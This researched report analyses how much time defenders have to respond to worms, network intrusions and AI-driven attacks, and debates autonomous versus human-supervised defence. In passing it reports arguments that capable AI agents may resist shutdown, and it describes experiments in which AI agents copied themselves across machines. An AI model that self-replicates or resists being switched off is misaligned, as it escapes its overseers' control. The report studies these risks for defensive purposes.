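# Decision deadlines in cyber, biological and physical defence against AI-driven attacks

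## What a decision deadline is and how to measure one

The decision deadline is the last moment at which defenders can choose a response to an attack and still prevent most of the harm. Security engineers have used versions of the idea since at least the 1990s, mainly to plan against robbers and saboteurs. It matters more now because AI systems carry out large parts of some cyberattacks, and in 2026 carried out a whole intrusion, without anyone directing each step. The attacker that worries people most is a rogue agent, meaning an AI system that acts by itself, outside its operators' control, towards ends they did not authorise.

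### The dispute over autonomous defence

Some researchers hold that people are too slow to stop such an attacker and that only AI acting on its own can do it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) puts this most bluntly, stating that autonomous attacks exceed human response capabilities "by orders of magnitude" and that the "only viable defense" is defensive AI of equal or superior ability, with the power to quarantine machines and even strike back. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which concerns the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, also treats AI agents as the only defenders fast enough. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated network defence, makes a narrower argument. Defenders have already automated detection and routine reactions but still make the higher-level decisions themselves, an arrangement the paper considers sound "while attacks moved at human speed" but no longer.

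In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025) see the agents themselves as the danger. They expect capable agents to develop a drive to preserve themselves, whatever goal their makers intended, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on. This would presumably include agents used for defence. The researchers propose instead a "Scientist AI", which explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals and takes no actions. It could serve as a guardrail on other AI systems by working out the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimating the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them. The action is blocked if that probability exceeds a threshold.

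The guardrail can block an action automatically before it happens, so nobody has to react quickly. But it restrains only the agents whose operators have installed it, and it does not check a rogue agent running on somebody else's machines. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) raises a related objection to safeguards on AI models in general, which is that they rely on assumptions about what attackers have and can do, and those assumptions weaken as capable agents spread. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a safe agentic superintelligence "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system".

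Bengio has since gone further. In an 80,000 Hours (2026) interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he describes the guardrail as the near-term step and an agentic Scientist AI as the next one. The agent would be built from the same predictor, by asking it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes the mathematical guarantees would carry over. This would bring the two camps closer than they were in 2025, but only once such an agent exists. Until then, AI that only advises leaves the response to people, who need time to act.

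Delegating the response to AI agents carries its own risk. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that the cyber agents best able to defeat an adversary's defences would also be the ones best able to resist being switched off. Defenders with a day to respond have little reason to take that risk, but those with ten seconds may have no choice but to delegate, because advice would reach them too late.

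### The calculation

To find out how much time there is, one works backwards from the harm. The point of no return is the moment after which a completed response no longer prevents most of it. Every response also takes a while to work once someone has ordered it, and this is its execution time. Subtracting the execution time from the point of no return gives the decision deadline. The decision time is whatever remains between noticing the attack and that deadline:

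decision time = point of no return − execution time − moment of noticing

The point of no return and the moment of noticing are clock readings, and both have to count from the same zero.

Suppose an intruder breaks into one machine in a company network and moves to a second machine 29 minutes later. Security firms call that interval the breakout time. An alert reaches an analyst after 5 minutes, and cutting the first machine off from the network takes 10. To stop the move, the analyst must order the cutoff by minute 19, which leaves 29 − 10 − 5 = 14 minutes to decide.

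Fourteen minutes is enough for someone who is watching and has the authority to act, but many organisations work differently. David Geer, a technology journalist, writes in *The Intent Architect* (2026), an AFCEA prize essay, that isolating a compromised server usually needs a manual approval, and he puts the wait at 20 minutes. He gives no source for the figure. With a 20-minute wait, the order goes out at minute 25 and takes effect at minute 35, six minutes too late. His remedy is for a human commander to authorise certain responses before an attack, such as isolating any machine that shows unauthorised movement through the network, and to review them afterwards.

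Quick automatic responses can do damage of their own. *Certifying Ghosts* cites some evidence of how much this matters, from 23 matches between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of attempts. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once the scoring required them to keep services available and prevent every intrusion.

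If the alert in the example arrives after 20 minutes instead of 5, the deadline has already passed at minute 19. The decision time is minus one minute, so even an instant decision fails. An AI that decides in a millisecond does not help here unless it also detects the attack sooner or shortens the 10 minutes of execution. People arguing about autonomy can easily miss this because they tend to assume that human deliberation takes up most of the time.

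The point of no return also depends on the response, so an attack has a separate decision deadline for each one. Isolating the first machine achieves little once the attacker has moved to other machines, but disconnecting the whole network, which disrupts the company far more, may still prevent most of the harm an hour later. The deadlines for less disruptive responses often pass first.

Older formulas are similar to this one. Winn Schwartau, who introduced "time-based security" in 1999, held that a system is safe if P > D + R, where P is how long its protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. His example is a jewellery robbery. The police need 20 seconds to analyse the alarm call, 20 more to dispatch a car and between one and four minutes to arrive. The robbers expect to take two minutes, and if the window gives no protection, detection and reaction together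 take 121 seconds. Schwartau's R includes both the 20 seconds of analysis and the driving time. Separating them makes it possible to ask how long people can spend thinking.

John Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), from a training course on guarding nuclear facilities, adds uncertainty about whether sensors detect the intruder. On any route an intruder might take, the critical detection point is the last sensor that leaves the guards enough time to arrive before the intruder finishes. The probability of interrupting the intruder is the probability that this sensor or an earlier one detects the intrusion. If two independent sensors before this deadline each detect an intruder half the time, the guards have a 75% chance of interrupting the intruder, and adding a perfect sensor just after the deadline doesn't raise it.

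Execution time can also matter more than everything else. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, describe the Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014. Detection was easy because he told ground control, but the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. and the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8:00 on weekdays, so it could not respond.

### When the harm keeps growing

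The idea of a single point of no return fits a robbery better than a computer worm or an epidemic, where harm builds up and every delay adds to it. For worms and epidemics, the useful quantity is the doubling time, d, which is how long the number of infected machines or people takes to double. A delay of length D multiplies the harm by 2^(D/d), until the attack runs out of targets. If the doubling time is ten minutes, a one-hour delay multiplies the harm by 64. If it is three days, the same delay increases the harm by about 1%.

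There is a point of no return when the number of targets is limited. Under the standard logistic curve, in which growth slows as fewer targets remain, an outbreak that starts from n₀ cases among N possible ones reaches half of them after d × log₂(N/n₀ − 1), where d is the initial doubling time. If "most of the harm" means more than half, stopping the spread completely can prevent most of the harm only before then. For one infected machine among a million, that is about 20 doubling times, or 20 minutes if d is one minute and two months if d is three days.

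The infection stays small for most of that time. After ten doublings, half the time has passed and only about 1,000 of the million machines are infected. Defenders who notice when 3% of machines are infected have about five doubling times left, which must cover the execution time. This calculation overestimates the time available, since it assumes a response that stops the spread at once, and most real responses only slow it.

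### Three things that "speed" can mean

A claim that AI attacks are fast may refer to how quickly single steps happen, how long the whole attack takes, or how much warning defenders get. These can change independently, and only the last two are in the formula.

"Machine speed" means that an agent takes individual steps faster than a person can follow, and it is a poor guide to how long the whole attack lasts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) claims that agentic AI compresses cyber engagements "from days to milliseconds", but this compares the length of a whole operation with the duration of one action inside it. If an operation takes ten days, eight of them computer work and two spent waiting for a delivery or a reply, making the computer work a thousand times faster cuts those eight days to about 12 minutes, and the operation still takes two days. Attackers can have human bottlenecks too.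 In the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets, according to *BlueSTAR*, but human operators stepped in at four to six decision points, so the campaign could go no faster than they did.

Siddik's review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (July 2026) treats speed as a "tempo property" that can make any kind of attack worse, since a high volume of automated action leaves less time for a human-paced response. But he finds no common measure of offensive and defensive tempo, and no human-paced baseline for comparison. Without a baseline, "orders of magnitude" can describe little more than the pace of individual steps. The only gain in defensive speed he reports came after the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, when language models, used only for analysis, helped investigators reconstruct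 events in hours instead of days. This is not evidence that defenders could have decided any sooner during the attack.

When officials discuss decision deadlines, they often seem to have warning time in mind. Thomas Lind, a former policy director at the White House's cyber office, told Nextgov that the spread of AI tools has drastically reduced response times for policymakers and defenders (*AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine*, 2026). But a shorter attack doesn't reduce warning time if defenders see it coming, and an attack that lasts for months can give no warning. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) quotes Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on physical protection, as saying that "delay without detection is not effective". A thick wall, for example, slows a burglar but doesn't alert anyone unless it has a sensor.

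Data on network intrusions show how badly this can go. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security breaches and found 1,795 incidents involving malware or hacking. Only 150 gave an exact time to discovery, and the average was 198 days. This is the dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before anyone finds out. Four incidents gave exact figures for both the first theft of data and the discovery, and in all four the theft came first:

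| Time from break-in to first theft of data | Time from break-in to discovery |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 2 months | 1 year |

In the slowest of these, the attackers took two months to get the first data out, and the victim found out ten months after that. If the first theft marks the point of no return, the decision time was negative in every row before any response had begun. Four cases are too few to give a rate, and a database of disclosed breaches tends to omit intrusions that defenders caught early. Some victims may also have lost most of their data after the first theft, which would move the point of no return later. Even so, a slow attack gives decision time only if somebody notices its early steps.

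### Where the clocks come from

Few incidents involving rogue AI agents have timelines that can be measured. Siddik's review had only two sets of incidents to draw on, both from tests of AI hacking ability in which models reached real organisations' systems. Most of the nine cases here therefore involve computer worms, break-ins to company networks, the patching of software flaws, a release of anthrax, a pandemic, and failures of power grids and pipelines. The intrusion at Hugging Face is the only real attack by AI agents among the nine. A government exercise and a scenario of AI takeover represent events that have not happened. A case qualifies if the onset of harm, the moment someone noticed and the length of the response can be placed on one timeline, at least roughly. The timescales range from minutes to years.

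Several of these cases had no attacker, but a virus or a failing power line can still show how fast harm spreads and how long a response takes. Execution times probably carry over best to attacks, since getting antibiotics to a city takes about as long whether the spores were released by accident or on purpose. Detection times carry over worst because a capable attacker can hide or wait for a holiday weekend, so defenders would probably get less warning than they had in an accident.

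## The Slammer worm of 2003, which spread in minutes

Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet on Saturday, 25 January 2003, had the shortest decision time of the nine cases. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help, and Slammer did this through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread, partly from traffic sent to unused ranges of internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so almost all of this traffic came from infected machines searching for others to infect.

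### Ten minutes

The first infections came slightly before 05:30 UTC. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a preliminary report on the same data, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute. After about three minutes the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a minimum because their sensors missed some machines due to mistakes in the worm's random-number generator.

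Under the growth formula, the worm could have spread from one machine to half of the 75,000 in about 16 doubling times of 8.5 seconds each, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds. It could have reached 90% three doubling times later, about 2 minutes and 45 seconds after it started.

Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send the next packet without waiting for a reply. The Code Red worm of 2001 had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. Slammer's spread slowed as it used up the bandwidth it depended on. Early on, each infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second on average. At that rate 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second, but the measured peak was only about a fifth of that because many connections were full and some networks had collapsed under the load.

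Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider a quick response. The blocks did nothing to limit the spread, because even the earliest came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. If the point of no return is when half the vulnerable machines are infected, it fell between two and ten minutes after the start. At the worm's original growth rate, operators who noticed it when it had reached 3% of its targets would have had about 43 seconds before that point to decide on a block and put it in place.

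Slammer carried no destructive code. Most of the damage came from overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights, cash machines out of service and failures at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Infected machines kept sending until somebody stopped them, so blocking the traffic still helped after an hour. If the worm had erased data on arrival, the blocks would have come too late to save that data. Identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days if Slammer had stopped sending after ten minutes.

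Slammer was also easy to block. It used a network port that few critical services need, so operators could close it with little disruption. Blocking a worm that used the port for ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

### How fast a quarantine has to be

How much faster would the blocking have had to be? Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, published in the same year, tried to answer this for worms in general. They used the logistic curve too, in the form of a growth rate for the infected share i of the vulnerable machines:

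di/dt = β × i × (1 − i), with β = r × N / 2³²

Here r is the number of probes an infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible internet addresses, about 4.3 billion. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine finds an average of β new victims per second.

The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second, so each infected machine found a new victim about every 20 minutes. Chance can speed up a worm's early spread, so each setting was simulated at least 100 times. The reported figure is the level of infection that 95% of the runs stayed below after 24 hours. The model's reaction time includes detecting an infection, telling all the participants and switching on the defence.

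They compared two defences. The first is a blacklist of infected addresses, so that everyone ignores their traffic. It kept the worm below 1% of machines only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, because each infected machine had to be listed before it found its next victim. The second is a filter that recognises the worm's own code. Once built after the first infection, it stops every later copy, so this defence allowed a reaction time of up to two hours.

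Both limits shrink quickly for faster worms. At 100 probes a second, keeping the infection to 10% requires a reaction within 3 minutes with a blacklist or 18 minutes with a filter. At 1,000 probes a second, even the filter has to be working within 2 minutes. Slammer comes close to this last case. In the model, only the product of the probe rate and the number of targets matters, so Slammer's 4,000 probes a second among 75,000 machines are equivalent to about 830 among 360,000.

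These figures assume that every network takes part, and the requirements become much harder to meet when some don't. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at three quarters of the customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters work better at large internet providers because most traffic passes through them, and filters at the 40 largest kept the infection below 5%. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold the infection below 18%, however quickly people or machines reacted. Those filters covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest.

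Defenders against a Slammer-like worm have about two minutes to detect it, communicate and carry out a response. An engineer on a Saturday who must understand the alert and then ask for permission will not finish in that time. Operators therefore have to decide beforehand, which is Geer's case for authorising some responses in advance. Administrators also had months to patch the flaw that Slammer exploited. The security researcher David Litchfield had found it in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public.

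Responses authorised in advance can cut off healthy machines by mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the action can be undone and how rarely harmless activity triggers it. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, argues for using such responses on alerts that have few innocent causes, such as those for the theft of stored passwords. He would isolate the machine and lock the account at once, because a company can reconnect a computer but cannot undo a ransom attack. He adds that most security products can already do this without generative AI.

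### WannaCry, stopped by accident

Hutchins himself stopped a worm, WannaCry, by hand. It appeared on Friday, 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS). The times below come from that report, Hutchins's own account (MalwareTech, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, 2017) and two other accounts.

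| British time, 12 May 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:44 to 9:00 am | WannaCry begins to spread |
| about 2:30 pm | Hutchins comes home from lunch and sees reports from hospitals across the country |
| between about 3:00 and 4:03 pm | He registers a web domain, and the worm stops spreading |
| 4:00 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
| after 6:23 pm | Hutchins learns what the registration did |
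| 6:45 pm | NHS England starts its plan for coordinating the response |

The sources differ by about an hour on when the domain was found and registered. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, Neino (2017) told the US Congress that his company, where Hutchins worked, found the domain at about 10 a.m. Eastern time (3 p.m. in Britain). The Wikipedia article *WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the registration at 15:03 UTC (4:03 p.m. in Britain). On either account, the worm had been spreading for six to seven and a half hours.

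Hutchins had run a copy of the worm and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered domain. He registered it, as he had several thousand others like it in the previous year, to count infected machines and warn their owners. WannaCry turned out to contain a check that made it shut down if the domain answered. For a while Hutchins feared that registering the domain had set off the encryption, because a colleague had told him so.

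So a person did stop WannaCry within hours, but he did so unintentionally. He was following a routine he had adopted long before, and it happened to work almost immediately. The attackers could have removed the check and tried again, as MalwareTech warned the next day.

The official response is a better guide to how long institutions take to act. NHS England took about ten hours after the attack began to set up a single point of coordination, and by then the worm had stopped. Local hospitals had never rehearsed the national plan. According to the National Audit Office, 46 hospital trusts that were not infected reported disruption, in some cases because they had switched off email and other systems when central advice did not arrive in time. The shutdowns made those trusts harder to reach. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

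Neino's figures suggest that the domain registration came before the point of no return. He estimated that 1 to 2 million systems may have been affected by then, and that the infection attempts blocked over the following month could have reached at least 10 to 15 million more. His company ran the domain and had an interest in reporting a large number, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion holds even if he exaggerated somewhat. If WannaCry doubled at a steady rate from one machine to between 1 and 2 million, its doubling time was roughly 20 minutes, about 140 times as long as Slammer's.

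### Worms that run on language models

In October 2026, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic had identified AI-powered worms as a new threat. These worms spread much more slowly than older ones.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Marcus Hutchins of MalwareTech puts the speed of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens a second. At the top of that range, a model takes a quarter of a second to write a 100-token instruction. In that time, a single machine infected with Slammer sent about 1,000 probes. Hutchins says WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems while a chatbot answered "hello".

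A scripted worm carries a fixed set of methods, so a machine protected against those is safe from it. An AI agent can examine the machine, try an attack and change its plan if that fails. Each step takes time, but the agent can break into machines that a scripted worm could not.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 seven-day trials of an agent-driven worm in an isolated test network of 33 machines. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines and went through about five generations. That works out at one doubling every 38 hours, or about 29 hours allowing for the shrinking number of targets. The researchers warn that these times may be too short, because all copies of the worm shared a pool of processors instead of relying on captured ones. However, the worm used a small model published in 2025, and newer models would presumably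 be quicker.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. An agent copied itself from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful hop. The researchers had prepared vulnerable targets, and an agent on the open internet would have to find its own. If every copy still made a new one every 50 minutes, there would be more than a million copies after about 17 hours.

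| Worm | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds |
| WannaCry, 2017 | roughly 20 minutes, assuming steady growth from one machine |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes |
| Palisade Research's agent, 2026 | 50 minutes, if every copy kept the measured pace |
| Guan and colleagues' worm, 2026 | 29 to 38 hours |

At these speeds people have hours or days to decide, provided they notice the worm. Noticing may be the harder part, because a worm that invents a new attack for each machine need not leave a common signature for a filter to match. Moore and colleagues foresaw this in 2003, writing that in the extreme case a filter would do no better than a blacklist. For the worm modelled on Code Red, a blacklist permits a reaction time of 20 minutes, compared with two hours for a filter. By the same reasoning, defenders facing a worm as slow as the one Guan and colleagues built would still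 have more than a day to isolate each infected machine, but they would have to find every one separately.

AI could shorten the time much more by helping people write ordinary worms. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main obstacle to another WannaCry is finding a flaw that lets code spread through widely used software without any user action. The WannaCry attackers had a tool for exploiting such a flaw in 2017 only because someone had leaked it from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such a tool within three months. Under that assumption, the group's median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

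The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both estimates predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look conservative. A worm written with such help would not need a language model once released, so it could spread as fast as its code and the network allowed. Defenders would again have about two minutes against a worm like Slammer.

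## Break-ins to company networks, 2021 to 2026

Slammer spread without human direction, but people still carry out the middle part of most break-ins to company networks. Marcus Hutchins of MalwareTech describes a typical ransomware attack. The intruders first get into one machine or one employee's account, often through an automated campaign that tries many targets. Security firms call this the foothold. The intruders then look for more powerful accounts and move to other machines. Once they control enough of the network, they can encrypt all of it at once and demand a larger ransom. Many also copy data beforehand so they can charge for keeping it secret.

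Such an attack has a separate point of no return for each kind of harm. Once the intruders move to a second machine, a step called the breakout, isolating a single computer no longer stops them. Once they first steal data, the company cannot make that data secret again, though it can still save its files. Once they encrypt the files, the company needs backups to restore them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the Google incident response firm's investigations in 2025, describes ransomware groups that destroy backups too.

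Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* found that extortion by encryption fell 15% in a year because more attackers skipped encryption and went straight to stealing data. A company that has planned only for encryption may therefore be working to the wrong deadline.

### How long each stage takes

The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time of criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025. The average in 2021 was 98 minutes, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives averages of 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike has recorded took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. Another security firm, ReliaQuest (2026), measured an average of 34 minutes in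 2025, down from 48 in 2024.

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team examined more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries between October 2024 and September 2025. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier (KBI.Media, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, 2026). Microsoft (2026), using data from July 2025 to June 2026, reports that one criminal group went from breaking in through a web-facing system to deploying ransomware in as little as 24 hours.

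| Event, timed from the break-in | Time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a second machine | 27 seconds | record | CrowdStrike |
| Move to a second machine | 29 minutes | average, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| Move to a second machine | 34 minutes | average, 2025 | ReliaQuest |
| Theft of data | 6 minutes | fastest case, 2025 | ReliaQuest |
| Theft of data | 72 minutes | fastest quarter of cases | Palo Alto Networks |
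| Ransomware | 24 hours | fastest case for one group | Microsoft |
| Discovery of the intruder | 14 days | median, 2025 | Mandiant |

A few slow intruders can raise the average, so it can overstate the time defenders have. Suppose ten intruders break out after 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 and 130 minutes. The average is 29 minutes, but seven of the ten are faster than that, and a company that always cuts off the first machine at minute 29 stops only three. CrowdStrike's announcement gives neither the spread nor the number of intrusions behind its average, so it doesn't show how many attackers a 29-minute response would beat.

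A record time shows that an attack that fast is possible, but one unusual intrusion can change the record greatly. The fastest data theft reported by ReliaQuest took 4 hours and 29 minutes in 2024 and 6 minutes in 2025, about 45 times faster, while the average breakout time it reported fell by only 29%. The 27-second breakout still matters to defenders of very sensitive networks because no analyst could respond in that time.

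The figure for the fastest quarter of intrusions is more useful for planning. If the slowest intrusion in that quarter took 72 minutes, a company that always contained intruders within 72 minutes would have prevented the theft in about three quarters of the cases. However, the sample includes only cases that Unit 42 was called in to investigate. Companies call in outside investigators when something has gone badly wrong, so the sample presumably leaves out many intrusions that their own staff stopped early.

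### What sellers of defences have to gain

Every firm in the table sells products or services for stopping intruders, and short times give customers a good reason to buy them. CrowdStrike correctly describes the fall from 48 to 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed, which is a 40% reduction in time. Palo Alto Networks announced that attacks were four times faster and attributed the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases", without explaining that these were the fastest quarter.

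Microsoft's claims about AI vary even within one report. The full document (Microsoft, 2026) opens by saying that AI has compressed the security cycle from days to minutes, while the web summary, Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), says that parts of the attack are shrinking from days to seconds. Palmer, a journalist, wrongly defines breakout time as the whole period from the break-in until the intruders leave with the data, which makes the 29-minute figure sound far more alarming than it is.

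Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". It blames human and systemic failures for the vast majority of breaches. Mandiant's owner sells AI for defence, so this finding is probably more reliable than one that would help its sales.

### Many victims hear it from the attacker

The median dwell time reported by Mandiant rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, while breakout times were falling. The two trends mostly concern different attackers, since criminals seeking a ransom move quickly and spies try to stay in the network. Mandiant attributes most of the rise in dwell time to espionage and to North Koreans hired as remote IT workers, cases in which the median was 122 days. Intruders who used one especially stealthy tool stayed an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how these intruders got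 in had usually been deleted by the time anyone noticed them.

In ransomware cases, defenders often lose all their decision time before they know about the attack. The attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of cases, and some other outsider did in another 15%. The remaining 41% of victims found out by themselves, though some may have noticed only when their files stopped opening. When the first alert is a ransom note, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI would have handled it. Palo Alto Networks says that investigators frequently find evidence of the attack in the logs afterwards, scattered across several systems that nobody had connected during the attack.

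In many intrusions, one criminal group gets the foothold, for example with a fake browser update, and hands it over to a second group that deploys the ransomware. According to Mandiant's report, the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. The second group can then begin its attack at any time, possibly much later, but defenders have less time to act before the hand-off. In 2022, a company that cleaned an infected machine within eight hours would have done so before the hand-off in more than half of these cases. Mandiant now advises companies to treat minor malware alerts as urgent.

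### From the alert to containment

After an alert, someone has to check that it isn't a false alarm and raise an incident. Others review the incident, and then somebody shuts the intruder out and locks the stolen accounts. Hutchins says this can take days. The analysts who see the alert often lack the authority to take the last step, and other departments join the discussion because locking an account may disrupt whoever depends on it. If intruders already have the account, wiping the first machine achieves little, because they have moved to other machines.

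In its announcement, ReliaQuest reports that organisations contained threats within 4 minutes when they used AI and automation, and took up to 16 hours by hand. The 4-minute figure suggests that cutting off an intruder is quick. If so, nearly all of the 16 hours goes on other things, including investigating, deciding and leaving the alert in a queue, where nobody is considering it. ReliaQuest doesn't separate these. Hutchins thinks the queue matters a great deal, because many companies switch on every possible alert and overwhelm their analysts with false ones.

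The comparison is also flawed because companies presumably automate their response to the clearest alerts and leave the difficult ones to people. A year earlier, ReliaQuest reported as little as 3 minutes with automation and 6.3 hours without it. Analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the mix of cases probably changed. It is also unclear whether 16 hours is a maximum or an average, because ReliaQuest wrote "up to" 16 hours in its announcement but its executive Mike McPherson called it the average.

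If the figures are taken at face value, a 16-hour response would be in time to stop a ransomware group that needs 24 hours, provided that the alert arrived within the first eight. It would be much too late to prevent data theft after 72 minutes. A 4-minute response would stop the average breakout if the alert arrived within 25 minutes, but it would be too slow to stop the fastest recorded breakout, which took 27 seconds.

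Software can shorten the investigation and still leave the decision to a person. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out suspicious log entries and has a language model answer questions about them, such as which machine is infected. Over 17 malware incidents, the best model found 94% of the correct answers on average, and an analysis took one to two minutes. If an alert arrives at minute 5, the analysis takes 2 minutes and the cutoff takes 10, an analyst has 12 minutes to approve the cutoff for it to finish before a breakout at minute 29. The system relies on search queries that people wrote in advance, so it can miss an attack that none of them covers.

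Fully automated defence has delays too. *BlueSTAR* gathers evidence in cycles and learns only in the next cycle whether an action worked. It found that even the best language model tested would fall behind the raw logs by a factor of 3.7, so fixed rules handle the clear cases and the model gets a condensed version of the rest. This combination did better than rules alone on two live practice networks. When an intruder kept coming back with a stolen password, the rules ended each session but didn't stop the intruder from returning, while the model cut off the account.

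BlueSTAR still needs people for some repairs. The password of a network's main administrator account may be stored in services and scheduled tasks that nobody has listed, and changing it during an attack could break them. The researchers conclude that no autonomous system can safely order that change. The software can restrict the account to contain the attack, but then has to call an operator. It seems sensible to automate containment and keep people in control of repairs, since containment has the earlier deadline.

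### People and automated defenders against the same attacker

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) tested whether people choose worse than software when they have enough time. The study recruited 83 online workers with jobs in software and IT services to play a 40-round game, and analysed the 80 who finished. The network had six points, each holding a different amount of data. In every round, the player chose one point to defend while an AI attacker chose one to attack, and the attacker succeeded only if the player had picked a different point. Two automated defenders played the same game against the same kind of attacker.

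Half the participants saw only the payoffs and the results, and they protected 85.3% of the data by value. The other half also saw estimates of where the attack was likely to go next, and they protected 85.9%, a difference well within chance. The automated defenders were ahead in rounds 11 to 20, and people were ahead in the rest. In the last ten rounds, both groups of people scored slightly higher than both automated defenders. Those rounds are the fairest test because the attacker played largely at random early on.

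The gaps were small, and the scores could not vary much because the attacker could take at most one point per round. The researchers regard the comparison between people and software as descriptive and note that the participants were not professional analysts. Still, there is no sign in the results that people made worse choices.

The game did not test speed, since the attacker waited for each player to choose. Participants took six to eight minutes on average for the 40 rounds, or about ten seconds per choice. The automated defenders finished all 40 rounds in less than a tenth of a second. Ten seconds is a negligible part of 29 minutes, but players were given six options to choose from, while an analyst with an ambiguous alert first has to work out what is happening and what the options are.

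### Is a person in the loop too slow?

McPherson of ReliaQuest says AI and automation let attackers move "faster than any human alone can combat", and that manual response cannot keep up. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike describes an "AI arms race" in which security teams must be faster than their adversaries. Hutchins, writing in September 2026, rejects this explanation of why companies lose and doesn't think AI defenders are the remedy.

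He points out that breakout times were already falling before generative AI. CrowdStrike's averages only partly support this. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so only the 14% fall from 98 to 84 minutes clearly came before it. The next three drops were larger, at 26%, 23% and 40%. But criminals needed time to adopt the new tools, and Mandiant saw AI playing little direct part even in 2025, so AI probably doesn't explain the drops in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 drop is harder to judge. CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity by attackers who use AI, but its announcement does not show that they broke out any faster than other attackers.

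Hutchins's simpler explanation is that intruders had not automated the middle of their attacks because they were winning without it. He thinks an ordinary script could do most of that work. He also expects AI defenders to have a harder job than AI attackers. An attacking agent usually finds out at once whether a step has succeeded, while a defending agent has to weigh many ambiguous signals and avoid shutting down systems the business needs.

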